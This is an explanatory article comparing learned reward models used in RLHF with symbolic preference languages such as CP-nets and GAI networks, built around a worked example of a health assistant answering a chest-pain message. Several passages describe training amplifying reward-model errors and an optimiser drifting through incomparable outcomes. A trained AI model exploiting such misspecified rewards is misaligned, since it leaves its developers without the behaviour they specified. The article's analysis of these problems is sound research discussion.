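# Compact symbolic preference languages as an alternative to learned reward models

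## Reward models, and preferences written as rules

A reward model is a neural network that gives each output of an AI system a single score. Developers fit it to comparisons that people or other AI systems have made between outputs, then train the AI system to produce outputs that score highly. A preference language serves a similar purpose, but it is a formal notation in which a person writes down which outcomes are better than others, or how much each is worth. Anyone who knows the notation can read the ranking. Researchers in artificial intelligence and decision theory developed several such languages, most of them in the 1990s and 2000s, for tasks such as planning and product configuration in which many choices interact. The main ones are CP-nets, generalized additive independence (GAI) networks, weighted logical goals and answer set programs. Whether they could do part of a reward model's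 job depends partly on their mathematical properties and partly on how well people can write and check preferences in them.

### From comparisons to a score

Lambert's online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (also called the RLHF Book) treats the recipe behind OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT as standard. Developers first teach a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they run reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

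A single comparison records which reply an annotator preferred, but usually not why. Suppose someone with crushing chest pain writes to a health assistant, which drafts two replies. Reply A tells the person in one line to call an ambulance. Reply B discusses possible causes for four paragraphs. If the annotator picks A, the dataset stores the message, the chosen reply and the rejected one.

To get from many such choices to a score, developers usually take the instruction-following model itself and attach a small extra layer, which turns the network's internal state at the end of a text into one number. They adjust the network until its numbers fit the choices under the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

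P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the two scores, and the right-hand side is the logistic function of their difference, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 0.73, so annotators should pick A nearly three times in four. Equal scores give 0.5, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

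The penalty for each pair during training is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's actual choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, so the less likely choice changes the network more. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences and notes that only the differences matter. Scores of 102 and 101 fit the data exactly as well as 2 and 1, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself, and the scale has no point at which a reply becomes acceptable.

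The model in training, called the policy, writes several replies to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. In a common version, an algorithm computes how far each score lies above or below the average for that prompt. If four replies score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, the average is 1.0, so the update makes the wording of the first reply more likely, leaves the second roughly unchanged and makes the other two less likely. Developers repeat this over many thousands of prompts. They also penalise the policy for drifting from the starting model. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the quantity to maximise as the policy's average score minus β times a measure of how far its outputs have drifted from those of the starting model. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization, trains the policy directly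 on the comparisons, without a separate scoring network, but it relies on the same Bradley-Terry assumption.

### What "opaque" means

*Rubrics as Rewards*, which proposes checklists as a substitute, calls reward functions of this kind opaque. A reward model's developers can still print every weight and reproduce every score, so "opaque" does not have to mean secret.

A learned reward model gives a score without a reason. If a reply gets 2.0, the number does not show whether the referral to an ambulance earned it, or the brevity, or a reassuring tone. The comparisons used to train the model may not settle this either. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of questions about professional topics, which tend to draw formal replies. If the topic and the tone always occur together in the data, no amount of that data can separate their effects,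 and the model may reward the wrong one. Nobody notices until the model scores a text that has one without the other.

Inspecting the network also doesn't reveal how it will score a new output. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, point out that a preference dataset usually covers a limited part of the possible prompts and replies, and that the data do not directly constrain the model outside this part. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, work through how loose the constraint can be. Suppose the data give reply X a 0.99 chance of beating reply Z, and Z a 0.02 chance of beating Y, but nobody has compared X with Y. Two trained models match the second figure exactly and come within 1% of the first, one at 0.9999 and the other at 0.9801. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives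 X a 0.995 chance of beating Y under the first model and a 0.50 chance under the second. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 0.96 for the first model, but their own formula gives 0.995.) The results differ so much because, near certainty, a tiny change in probability corresponds to a large change in score. A probability of 0.9801 means a gap of 3.9 between the scores of X and Z, while 0.9999 means a gap of 9.2. This is arithmetic on the formula, not a measurement of deployed reward models, but it shows that two models can be almost identical on the pairs that people labelled and disagree badly on a new pair.

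Optimisation makes such errors worse. If a reward model only graded a random sample of replies, its mistakes might roughly cancel. But a policy in training moves toward whatever scores highly, including replies that the reward model overrates, and so amplifies the errors "rather than averaging over them", as Formenti and colleagues put it. Their remedy illustrates how much work it takes to find the errors from outside. They train two language models to generate pairs of replies on which an ensemble of preference models disagrees, and treat those pairs as candidates for new human labels. They concede that disagreement is only a heuristic sign of error, since all the members of an ensemble may agree on the wrong answer.

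Written rubrics share this last problem. *RubricCraft* (2026), a study of how to derive grading criteria, observes that once a written rubric becomes a reward, training optimizes the policy for its defects too. The advantage of a written objective is that a person has a chance of finding the defects by reading it before training starts, which is a narrower advantage than its advocates sometimes suggest.

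### Learned rewards in late 2026

Developers now use several kinds of reward side by side. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes human feedback, verifiable rewards and rubrics. A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the answer. For example, if a model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, the program checks whether it returned 77. A rubric lists criteria in ordinary language, and a language model judges whether the output meets each one. According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), reinforcement learning on verifiable or rubric-graded rewards is now a standard stage of training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises developers to make tasks verifiable whenever possible, partly because they can reason about what they are pushing the model toward when the reward is a known computation. It also acknowledges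 that open-ended helpfulness is mostly hard to make verifiable.

Learned reward models are still used there, in several forms. *Rufus-Air* (2026) ends its training with RLHF on 75,815 prompts, using an openly available Bradley-Terry model for every reward. According to the paper, the scores are unbounded and noisy, and a higher score does not always mean a better reply. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses verifiers on checkable tasks and, on everything else, a "generative" reward model, a language model that reasons about a reply before scoring it. This model is also trained on preference pairs, with a loss like the one above. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops conventional scalar reward models altogether. On tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself grades outputs, guided by rubrics.

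Opinions differ on whether generative reward models are better. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which they generalised better than Bradley-Terry models, while the RLHF Book reports that Bradley-Terry models tend to score higher on tests of reward models. A generative model produces text that looks like a reason, but that text is also the output of a neural network, and nobody can tell in advance what the network will write about the next reply.

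The companies with the leading models don't publish their full training recipes, so no one can properly count which scoring methods they use. Lambert writes that models trained heavily on verifiable rewards still go through a lot of RLHF, and the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* describes the clean split between subjective and verifiable scoring as a teaching device that rarely holds in practice. On the published evidence, learned judges have not lost ground since 2025, though plain networks that output a single number have.

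### Describing outcomes by attributes

Preference languages begin by replacing the raw text of a reply with a short description. An attribute is a named property with a small set of possible values, and an outcome is one complete assignment of values to all the attributes. For the assistant that answers someone in an emergency, three yes/no attributes will do:

- R: the reply refers the person to emergency care.
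- D: the reply is detailed; otherwise it is brief.
- T: the reply adds home-care tips.

With ¬ for "not", the one-line instruction to call an ambulance is the outcome R, ¬D, ¬T, and the four paragraphs on possible causes are ¬R, D, ¬T. Now write down what the assistant's designers want:

- Referring is better than not referring.
- If the reply refers, brief is better than detailed; if it does not refer, detailed is better than brief.
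- If the reply is detailed, tips are better than no tips; if it is brief, no tips are better.

These preferences are invented for illustration and have no clinical authority, but there are reasons for them. A long reply doesn't help someone who should be calling an ambulance. If the reply doesn't direct the person anywhere for help, detail at least gives them something to act on. Tips fit in a long reply but would take up too much of a short one.

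In the second preference, the value of detail (D) is negative when R holds and positive when it does not. A scoring rule that gives each attribute a fixed number of points cannot express this. Such dependence is common in real preferences about text. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use a similar case, in which the best degree of conciseness is higher for a summary than for creative writing.

Three yes/no attributes give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes, few enough to rank by hand. Each further attribute doubles the number, so n attributes give 2ⁿ outcomes. Ten attributes give 1,024, and thirty give more than a billion. Nobody can fill in or check a table of that length, so a usable language has to be compact. It must describe a ranking of all 2ⁿ outcomes in a text that grows with the number of statements a person wants to make. The three preferences above already do this on a small scale.

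No notation can express every ranking compactly. With 20 attributes, there are so many possible rankings that most take about 19 million bits each to specify. Compact languages are therefore short only for rankings with some regularity, such as "T matters only through D", and they differ mainly in which regularities they exploit.

### Order and amount

Some preference languages are ordinal and express only which of two outcomes is better. Others are numerical and assign each outcome a value, or utility, which also expresses how much better it is. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 give the same order as 100, 2 and 1, so an ordinal language can't distinguish them, but they lead to different choices under uncertainty. Suppose someone can have either the middle outcome for certain or an even chance of the best and the worst. With the first set of utilities they should be indifferent, and with the second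 they should gamble.

An ordinal specification can also leave two outcomes incomparable, implying neither that one is better nor that they are equal. For example, one long reply (R, D, ¬T) refers the person to emergency care but offers no tips, while another (¬R, D, T) offers tips but no referral. Most people would want the first to win. Whether it does depends on whether the language applies the preference for referral only to replies that are otherwise alike, or lets it override all lower-ranked preferences.

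A single numerical score leaves no such gap, because any two numbers can be compared. However, Zhang and colleagues note that people sometimes prefer apple to banana, banana to cherry, and cherry to apple, and that no assignment of scores can reproduce such a circle. On such data, Bradley-Terry reward models did no better than random guessing.

Annotators judge which of two replies is better, but a reward model outputs a numerical score for each. The gap between two scores reflects how reliably people choose one reply over the other, which need not match how much the difference matters. If nearly everyone picks the version of a reply without a typing error, the formula assigns a wide gap to a trivial difference. Developers could also ask annotators how strongly they prefer a reply, and Meta used such ratings for Llama 2. However, the RLHF Book reports that Meta removed them for Llama 3 after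 the benefit shrank, and that most developers keep only the direction of the choice.

### The case for each

Learned reward models don't require anyone to list the attributes of a good reply. RLHF arose for problems that people find hard to specify, and much of what makes a reply good is hard to specify. The RLHF Book gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the user to stop overthinking it; another acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run. Most readers can say at once which they prefer, but would struggle to name the properties that decided it, let alone all those that might matter in other messages. A reward model takes the texts themselves as input. Someone writing a specification has to choose the attributes in advance, and any attribute they miss has no effect on the ranking. A person or another neural network then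 has to decide whether a given text has each attribute, such as whether it "refers to emergency care".

Written preferences can be checked against cases that have not happened. A hospital that deployed the assistant could check all eight outcomes at once to see whether a reply without a referral ever ranks above one with a referral. With a reward model, it could only test samples. If the hospital disliked the result, it could change one line of the written preferences, whereas with a reward model it would have to collect new comparisons, retrain, and test again for side effects. Formal objectives can also support guarantees. *RubricCraft* recounts that researchers outside language modelling compile requirements about the order of events into a small state machine that shapes the reward, and can prove that the learned policy will satisfy the requirement with the highest achievable probability.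 A score fitted to comparisons comes with no such guarantee, though the guarantee covers only the requirement as written.

A short specification can describe a ranking about which even simple questions take a lot of computation to answer. Theorists measure this difficulty by how the computation grows with the length of the specification. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in time bounded by a polynomial in that length. It is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every problem whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem. The second level of the polynomial hierarchy adds questions of the form "is there a choice that works against every possible reply to it?", and PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. These labels describe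 the worst case as specifications grow. A query that is NP-hard in general can therefore be trivial for three binary attributes, where a program can check all eight outcomes, but infeasible for some specifications with three hundred.

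## CP-nets: preferences stated with all else equal

CP-nets (conditional preference networks) apply each preference only to outcomes that are otherwise alike. In a CP-net, "referring is better than not referring" means that adding a referral improves a reply if its other attributes stay the same. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011), first published in 2004, gives the standard account of the language. It illustrates this reading with a story from the philosopher Hansson, who told his wife as they discussed what to buy for the living room that a round table is better than a square one. He meant a round table that differed from the square one in little except shape, not any round table regardless of price or finish. Such preferences are usually called *ceteris paribus*, Latin for "all else being equal".

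### The graph and its tables

To build a CP-net, a person names, for each attribute, the other attributes that could change how they rank its values. These are its parents. The net is a directed graph with arrows from each parent to its children, plus a table for each attribute. The table has one row for each combination of the parents' values, and each row ranks the attribute's own values from best to worst.

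In the health-assistant example, the preference for referral (R) depends on nothing. The preferred length (D) depends on whether the reply refers, and the preference about tips (T) depends on the length. The graph is therefore the chain R → D → T, with these tables:

| Attribute | When | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | always | referral | no referral |
| D | the reply refers | brief | detailed |
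| D | the reply does not refer | detailed | brief |
| T | the reply is detailed | tips | no tips |
| T | the reply is brief | no tips | tips |

A chain of thirty yes/no attributes would need 59 rows to cover more than a billion outcomes. The representation is no longer compact when an attribute has many parents, since an attribute with twenty yes/no parents requires a table of over a million rows.

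If a row ranks value x of an attribute above value x′ when the parents have the values u, then the outcome (u, x, y) must rank above (u, x′, y) for every setting y of the remaining attributes. A complete ranking of the outcomes satisfies the net if it meets all these requirements. One outcome dominates another if it ranks higher in every ranking that satisfies the net.

Dominance can be tested without listing rankings. An improving flip changes one attribute to a value that its table ranks higher and leaves the other attributes unchanged. Boutilier and colleagues prove that, in a net whose arrows form no cycle, one outcome dominates another exactly when a chain of improving flips leads from the second to the first. A chain implies dominance because a table row requires every ranking to prefer the result of each flip, and rankings are transitive. For the converse, they show that if no chain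 exists, some ranking respects every flip but places the second outcome above the first.

### The order over the eight replies

The best reply is R, ¬D, ¬T, the one-line instruction to call an ambulance. Adding tips to a brief reply makes it worse, so R, ¬D, T comes second. Making that reply detailed makes it worse again, because brevity is preferred when the reply gives a referral, so R, D, T comes third.

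Two changes make the detailed reply R, D, T worse. Removing the tips gives R, D, ¬T, and removing the referral gives ¬R, D, T. Making both changes gives ¬R, D, ¬T, which is worse than either. Shortening that reply to ¬R, ¬D, ¬T makes it worse still, because detail is better when there is no referral. Adding tips to this brief reply gives the worst outcome, ¬R, ¬D, T.

| Position | Reply | Preferences it violates |
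|---|---|---|
| 1 | R, ¬D, ¬T | none |
| 2 | R, ¬D, T | tips |
| 3 | R, D, T | length |
| 4 or 5 | R, D, ¬T | length and tips |
| 4 or 5 | ¬R, D, T | referral |
| 6 | ¬R, D, ¬T | referral and tips |
| 7 | ¬R, ¬D, ¬T | referral and length |
| 8 | ¬R, ¬D, T | all three |

The five rows order 27 of the 28 pairs. The exception is the pair in fourth and fifth place, R, D, ¬T and ¬R, D, T, which are incomparable. No improving flip removes a referral, so no chain leads from R, D, ¬T to ¬R, D, T. In the other direction, the only improving flip from ¬R, D, T adds the referral and gives R, D, T, which already ranks above R, D, ¬T, so no chain leads back to R, D, ¬T. Boutilier and colleagues give a dinner example with the same structure, in which the main course affects the choice of soup and the soup affects the choice of wine. The corresponding pair of dinners is also unordered.

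The table also implies a priority that nobody wrote down. R, D, T is the wrong length for a reply that refers, and ¬R, D, T is the right length for one that does not, yet the first dominates the second. Violating the preference for a parent is worse than violating the preference for its child. This follows from the all-else-equal reading, and Boutilier and colleagues call it somewhat surprising. Anyone who draws an arrow only to record that one preference depends on another has also ranked the two attributes by importance. The priority does not extend to combinations of violations. The unordered pair has one violation at the top of the chain against two lower down, and the tables don't determine which is worse.

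### Adding statements of importance

The gap would not matter if the assistant could always produce the best reply. Brafman, Domshlak and Shimony (2011), in *On Graphical Modeling of Preference and Importance*, point out that budgets and other constraints often rule out the best outcome. Suppose the service that runs the assistant requires detailed replies, and a length limit leaves room for a referral or tips but not both. The candidates are then (R, D, ¬T), which tells the person to seek emergency care; (¬R, D, T), which gives tips but no referral; and (¬R, D, ¬T), which gives neither. The specification ranks the third below the other two but does not rank those two against each other.

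No ordinary CP-net can fix this while keeping the rest of the order. For the referral to take priority, the outcome R, D, ¬T must come fourth and the outcome ¬R, D, T fifth, with nothing between them. These outcomes differ in two attributes, and a CP-net can only connect outcomes through steps that each change one attribute.

Brafman and colleagues therefore add statements of relative importance to the language and call the result a TCP-net, where the T stands for tradeoffs. "X is more important than Y" means that when two outcomes differ only in X and Y, the one with the better value of X is preferred, whatever the values of Y. These statements can also be conditional. In one of their examples, a traveller who has to give a talk the next day cares more about the length of the journey than about the airline, and otherwise cares more about the airline.

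For the health assistant, adding the single statement "R is more important than T" makes the order over all eight replies total, because the two unordered replies differ only in those attributes. The arrow between R and D already makes R more important than D. Every reply that refers then ranks above every reply that doesn't, regardless of length or tips.

Extra statements can also introduce contradictions. Suppose someone adds the opposite statement, "T is more important than R". Among brief replies, where no tips is the better value, this puts ¬R, ¬D, ¬T above R, ¬D, T, but the original tables rank ¬R, ¬D, ¬T seventh and R, ¬D, T second. Brafman and colleagues identify a class of TCP-nets that are free of such conflicts. Roughly, in these nets the arrows for dependence and importance together never form a cycle, whatever values the conditions take.

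Importance statements about pairs of attributes do not always settle larger tradeoffs. Suppose three desirable attributes A, B and C have no arrows between them, and A is declared more important than B and than C. An outcome with only A is still incomparable to one with B and C but not A, because the two differ in all three attributes. Brafman and colleagues deliberately leave out importance statements about larger groups because they believe that people do not find them natural to make, and that including them would give up much of the graph's computational advantage.

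### Finding the best outcome

A program can find the best outcome of an acyclic net in one pass. It visits each attribute after its parents and gives it the best value in the row that matches the parents' values. For the health assistant, it chooses a referral, then a brief reply because there is a referral, then no tips because the reply is brief. The time grows in proportion to the number of attributes.

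The result is best because the same pass improves any other outcome until it reaches this one. From the worst reply, ¬R, ¬D, T, the first step adds a referral, the second leaves the length alone, and the third removes the tips. Each step is either an improving flip or no change, so the final reply dominates all the others.

The method still works if some attributes have fixed values, because the pass can skip them. Boutilier and colleagues describe a system that uses it to lay out a medical record with six components, including a CT image, two X-rays and a physician's notes. Each component has two to six display options, which makes 432 possible layouts. The physician's preferences include hiding the CT image and, if it is hidden, showing the newer X-ray divided into segments. When a viewer zooms in on one corner of the CT image, the program fixes that choice and makes a new pass. The new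 layout shows the X-ray without segments and adds a summary of the notes.

A constraint that links attributes, such as "a referral or tips, but not both", is harder to handle because it doesn't fix the value of any single attribute. A program may have to compare the feasible outcomes with one another.

### Ordering queries

A CP-net supports two kinds of comparison between outcomes. A dominance query tests whether the net implies that one outcome is better than another. An ordering query tests only whether at least one ranking that satisfies the net puts the first outcome above the second. The answer to an ordering query is yes whenever the second outcome does not dominate the first.

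Boutilier and colleagues give a quick test for ruling out dominance. If two outcomes differ on an attribute but agree on all its ancestors in the graph (its parents, their parents and so on), the outcome with the worse value for that attribute cannot dominate the other. The two unordered replies differ on R, which has no parents, and R, D, ¬T has the better value, so ¬R, D, T does not dominate it. R, D, ¬T does not dominate ¬R, D, T either, but the test cannot show this. The only other attribute on which the replies differ is T, and they also differ on R, which is an ancestor of T.

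So the test can miss a correct "yes", but for any two distinct outcomes it shows that at least one of the two orders is allowed, in time proportional to the number of attributes. That is enough to sort a list of outcomes without placing a dominated one above the outcome that dominates it. Boutilier and colleagues suggest using this to display products to a customer, where any order that respects the customer's statements will do. Sorting the eight replies this way puts R, D, ¬T above ¬R, D, T. The preference tables also allow the opposite order, so the ranking of these two replies comes from the algorithm rather than from the person who wrote the tables.

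### What a full dominance test costs

A dominance query is a search for a sequence of improving flips through a graph of up to 2ⁿ outcomes. The difficulty depends on the shape of the net. If all attributes are yes/no and each has at most one parent, an algorithm that works upward from the ends of the branches never has to undo a step, and it takes time proportional to the square of the number of attributes. It could not do much better, because in some nets where the attributes form a chain, even the shortest sequence of flips has quadratic length. An attribute high in the chain may have to flip repeatedly so that those below it can change.

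In a polytree, attributes may have several parents, but the graph has no loops, even ignoring the direction of the arrows. A wrong flip can now lead to a dead end. Boutilier and colleagues show that the problem can still be solved in polynomial time for yes/no attributes if no attribute has more than a fixed number of parents.

Slightly richer graphs make it NP-hard. Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018), in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*, prove this for acyclic nets of yes/no attributes in which no attribute has more than three parents and at most one directed path connects any two attributes. The earlier proof had needed up to six parents. They start from satisfiability, the problem of whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses such as "x or y or not z", and every clause must hold. They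 then build a net that imitates the formula:

- For each variable x, the net has two switches, "x-true" and "x-false". Both start off. On is always better, so a chain of improving flips can turn each switch on once and never off again. The target outcome has both on, which leaves only the order open.
- Each clause has a marker for each of its three terms. A marker for x can improve to on only while x-true is on and x-false is still off. A marker for "not x" needs the reverse. At all other times, off is the better value for the marker.
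- Each clause also has a lamp, which can improve to on while at least one of its markers is on. It may then stay on, since nothing obliges a chain to make every flip available to it.

In the target outcome, all switches and lamps are on and all markers are off again. Turning on x-true first means choosing "true" for x, because the markers for x can turn on only if x-true comes first. Turning on x-false first means choosing "false". A chain of improvements therefore reaches the target exactly when some choice of truth values satisfies every clause, so a fast general method for dominance queries would also solve satisfiability quickly.

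If the formula has no solution, the starting outcome and the target are incomparable. Confirming that two outcomes are incomparable is therefore co-NP-hard, which means at least as hard as confirming that a formula has no solution. Finding every gap in a large specification can thus take as much work as using it. Answering an ordering query exactly is also co-NP-hard, which is why the quick test has to miss some cases.

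The problem may be harder for acyclic nets in general. The length of the shortest chain of flips for some queries grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so a chain is not always a short proof. When Lukasiewicz and Malizia wrote, it was still an open question whether short proofs of another kind exist.

When cycles are allowed, dominance is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in PSPACE. Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues (2008) prove this in *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* by reducing from planning, the problem of finding a sequence of actions that turns a starting state into a goal state. An action such as "if the door is unlocked, open it" becomes a table row in which open is better than closed when the door is unlocked. A plan then corresponds to a chain of improving flips. An action can change several things at once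 but a flip changes only one, so the proof first breaks each action into single changes and adds an attribute that records which action is under way. It then adds more attributes so that the tables cover every case without conflict, as a CP-net requires.

These are worst cases, and good search methods do better on small random nets. Laing, Thwaites and Gosling (2017), in *Rank Pruning for Dominance Queries in CP-Nets*, compute a number for each outcome such that every improving flip raises it by at least a known amount. A search can then abandon any branch where the number is already too high for the remaining flips to reach the target. They tested the method on 100 random nets of each size from three to ten yes/no attributes, with ten queries per net. It visited fewer outcomes and took less time than two older methods, and the work it required grew more slowly with the size of the net. However,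 a program can examine every outcome of a ten-attribute net, so the experiment is weak evidence about specifications with hundreds of attributes.

### Cycles and contradictions

An acyclic CP-net with strict preferences is always consistent. We can construct a ranking that satisfies it by taking an attribute without parents, putting all outcomes with its best value first, and ordering each resulting group in the same way by the remaining attributes.

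Cycles remove this guarantee. Suppose a later editor of the health assistant's specification decides that tips take up space, and replaces the two rows for length so that brief is better if the reply has tips and detailed is better if it has none. The rows for tips still prefer tips in a detailed reply and no tips in a brief one. A detailed reply with tips can now be improved by making it brief, then by removing the tips, then by making it detailed, and then by adding tips. This produces the original reply, so the specification implies that the reply is better than itself. Goldsmith and colleagues use a net of this form to show that a net can be inconsistent even when each of its tables is complete and free of conflict. No ranking satisfies such a net, and a program that kept making improvements could cycle through the same replies without ever stopping.

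Other cycles cause no inconsistency. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a diner who wants meat with red wine and red wine with meat, but fish with white wine and white wine with fish. The food and wine preferences depend on each other, but they are consistent. The two best meals, meat with red wine and fish with white, are incomparable. No acyclic net expresses the same preferences. Deciding whether a net with cycles is consistent is PSPACE-complete in general, as hard as deciding dominance. Boutilier and colleagues mostly avoid the issue by requiring acyclic graphs. They note that one can often merge the attributes in a cycle into a single attribute with more values, though this makes the tables larger.

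Even an acyclic net can be inconsistent if it allows ties. Suppose a person doesn't mind whether a reply is formal or casual, but wants the greeting to match. A formal reply with a formal greeting beats a formal reply with a casual greeting, which ties with a casual reply with a casual greeting. That beats a casual reply with a formal greeting, which ties with the first reply, so the first reply is preferred to itself. The person's wish is coherent, but the net gives formality priority by making it a parent of the greeting, while also treating formal and casual as tied. Ties are safe as long as the tables of the child attributes do not distinguish between the tied values.

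### Incomparable outcomes under optimisation

One can defend a CP-net for leaving some outcomes unranked. Boutilier and colleagues write that all-else-equal statements "do not imply a stance on specific value tradeoffs", and they think many users can't supply much more than simple qualitative rankings. If the hospital never said how a missing referral compares with the wrong length and missing tips, "incomparable" accurately reports what it said and identifies a question to ask it. A reward model's scores would hide that question because they rank every pair, whether or not anyone's comparisons bore on it.

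The opposing view is that the question can't stay open during training, because the kind of training used with reward models needs a number for every reply. A developer therefore has to turn the order into a score, and could do so with the numbers that Laing and colleagues use to speed up their search. In the health example, an attribute contributes its full weight if it has the better value in its row and half if it has the worse. The weights, which follow from the shape of the graph, are 3 for R, 1 for D and ¼ for T. R, D, ¬T scores 3 + 0.5 + 0.125 = 3.625, and ¬R, D, T scores 1.5 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.75, so the reply with the referral ranks higher.

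Another developer might instead subtract 4 points for violating the preference about referral, 3 for length and 2 for tips. This score also respects all five rows. But R, D, ¬T now loses 5 points and ¬R, D, T only 4, so the reply without a referral wins. Both scores fit the specification, but the choice between them determines whether the patient is told that it is an emergency. Laing and colleagues similarly point out that scores derived from such statements by an earlier method are consistent with the statements but cannot otherwise be claimed to measure what the user wants.

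Letting the optimiser make any change that the net does not count as worse is no safer than using scores. Suppose a specification calls for replies that are in plain language, name a source and are short, with no arrows between the three. The optimiser starts with a long reply that is in plain language and names a source. It moves to a short reply that is not in plain language and names no source, which is incomparable to the first. It then moves to a long reply in plain language with no source, which is incomparable to the second. The net counts neither step as worse, but the final reply is strictly worse than the first. If some other pressure, such as user ratings, favours each step, the specification does not stop the optimiser from taking it. None of the work described here trained an AI system against a CP-net, so this is an argument from the definitions, not an observed failure.

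Gaps of this kind can be very common. *Reasoning With Conditional Ceteris Paribus Preference Statements* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2013), the online copy of the 1999 paper that introduced CP-nets, mentions that three unrelated attributes leave several outcomes unordered. In that case, 9 of the 28 pairs are incomparable. With ten unrelated yes/no attributes, one outcome dominates another only if it is at least as good on all ten, and about 89 percent of pairs are incomparable. The health example has a single gap because its attributes form a chain, and each arrow adds a priority. A plain checklist of desirable properties has no arrows, so it lacks these priorities.

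The defence of incompleteness is therefore convincing when a person decides the open cases, but much less so when software does. The software's tie-breaking rule is part of the objective, so someone has to write it down and check it along with the tables. A cautious rule would accept a new reply only if it dominates the one the optimiser started from. That prevents the drift in the last example, but it also rules out most changes. If the starting reply meets five of ten unrelated criteria, only 31 of the other 1,023 outcomes would count as improvements.

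## GAI networks: utilities built from small overlapping tables

The simplest numerical utility is a points system, in which each value of each attribute earns some points and an outcome's utility is the total. Such a utility is called additive. For the health assistant it would have the form

u(reply) = a(referral) + b(length) + c(tips)

Most procedures for rating people or products on several criteria assume, often implicitly, that the criteria are independent in this way, as Fishburn noted in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965).

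The assistant's preferences do not fit the formula, because c(tips) would have to be larger than c(no tips) for detailed replies and smaller for brief ones.

An additive utility can fail even when no preference reverses. In *Graphical models for preference and utility* (2013, first published 1995), Bacchus and Grove describe a person whose utility is 5 for being healthy and wealthy, 2 for being only healthy, 1 for being only wealthy and 0 for being neither. Scoring health as 2 and wealth as 1 would rank these outcomes correctly. But wealth adds 3 if the person is healthy and only 1 if not, which affects choices between gambles. Suppose one gamble makes all four outcomes equally likely and another gives an even chance of both or neither. Each gives a one-half chance of health and a one-half chance of wealth, so every additive utility values them equally, but this person's expected utility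 is 2 for the first and 2.5 for the second. The sizes of utilities matter in training for the same reason, because a policy learns to maximise its average score over the replies it might write.

### Tables that share attributes

Generalized additive independence (GAI) keeps the sum but lets each term depend on a group of attributes:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₘ(xₘ)

Here x is a complete outcome, x₁ is the part of it that concerns the first group, and u₁ is a table with one number for each combination of values in that group. The groups may overlap.

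The decision theorist Peter Fishburn introduced this form in 1967 and gave an exact condition for when it applies. The 2005 paper *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) restates the condition. A person's utility has the GAI form for a given set of groups exactly when the person is indifferent between any two lotteries over outcomes that agree on the probability of every combination of values within each group.

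For the assistant, the groups are referral with length and length with tips. Two versions of the assistant could both always write detailed replies but combine referrals and tips differently. The first gives both a referral and tips half the time and neither the other half. The second gives only a referral half the time and only tips the other half. Each version gives a referral in half of its replies and tips in half, so the condition requires the designers to be indifferent between them. But they might not be indifferent if they worry that tips without a referral encourage patients to stay at home. They would then need a table that contains both referral and tips.

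Bacchus and Grove gave the form its present name. They wrote that they had not seen the condition defined in the literature, so they appear to have rediscovered it rather than knowingly revived it. Deutsch and Malmborg (1982) had already adapted Fishburn's formula for attributes with overlapping dependencies.

To help people find suitable groups, Bacchus and Grove ask, for each pair of attributes, whether it matters if their values are correlated when everything else is fixed. If it does, the two attributes are linked. The utility is then a sum of tables over the largest sets of attributes that are all linked to each other. For the assistant, referral is linked to length and length to tips, which gives the two groups above. The method can miss some structure. Three attributes that interact only in pairs need only three small tables, but because all three are linked, the method produces one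 table over all of them. In *CUI Networks*, Engel and Wellman (2008) argue that GAI conditions are hard to identify when they don't come from such pairwise judgements. They propose networks based on a weaker kind of independence, which require a more complicated formula than a sum.

### The health assistant in numbers

These two tables express the assistant's preferences:

| u₁ | Brief | Detailed |
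|---|---|---|
| Referral | 10 | 8 |
| No referral | 0 | 2 |

| u₂ | Brief | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Tips | 0 | 1 |
| No tips | 1 | 0 |

Adding one entry from each gives the utility of every reply:

| Reply | u₁ | u₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, ¬D, ¬T | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| R, ¬D, T | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| R, D, T | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| R, D, ¬T | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| ¬R, D, T | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| ¬R, D, ¬T | 2 | 0 | 2 |
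| ¬R, ¬D, ¬T | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ¬R, ¬D, T | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The totals agree with all 27 comparisons that the CP-net implies. They also rank the pair it left open, giving 8 to the detailed reply with a referral and no tips and 3 to the one with tips and no referral. The penalties of 4, 3 and 2 from the CP-net example also fit into two tables of this shape, but they rank this pair in the opposite order. Either way, the ranking is now part of the specification, where the hospital can find it and object to it.

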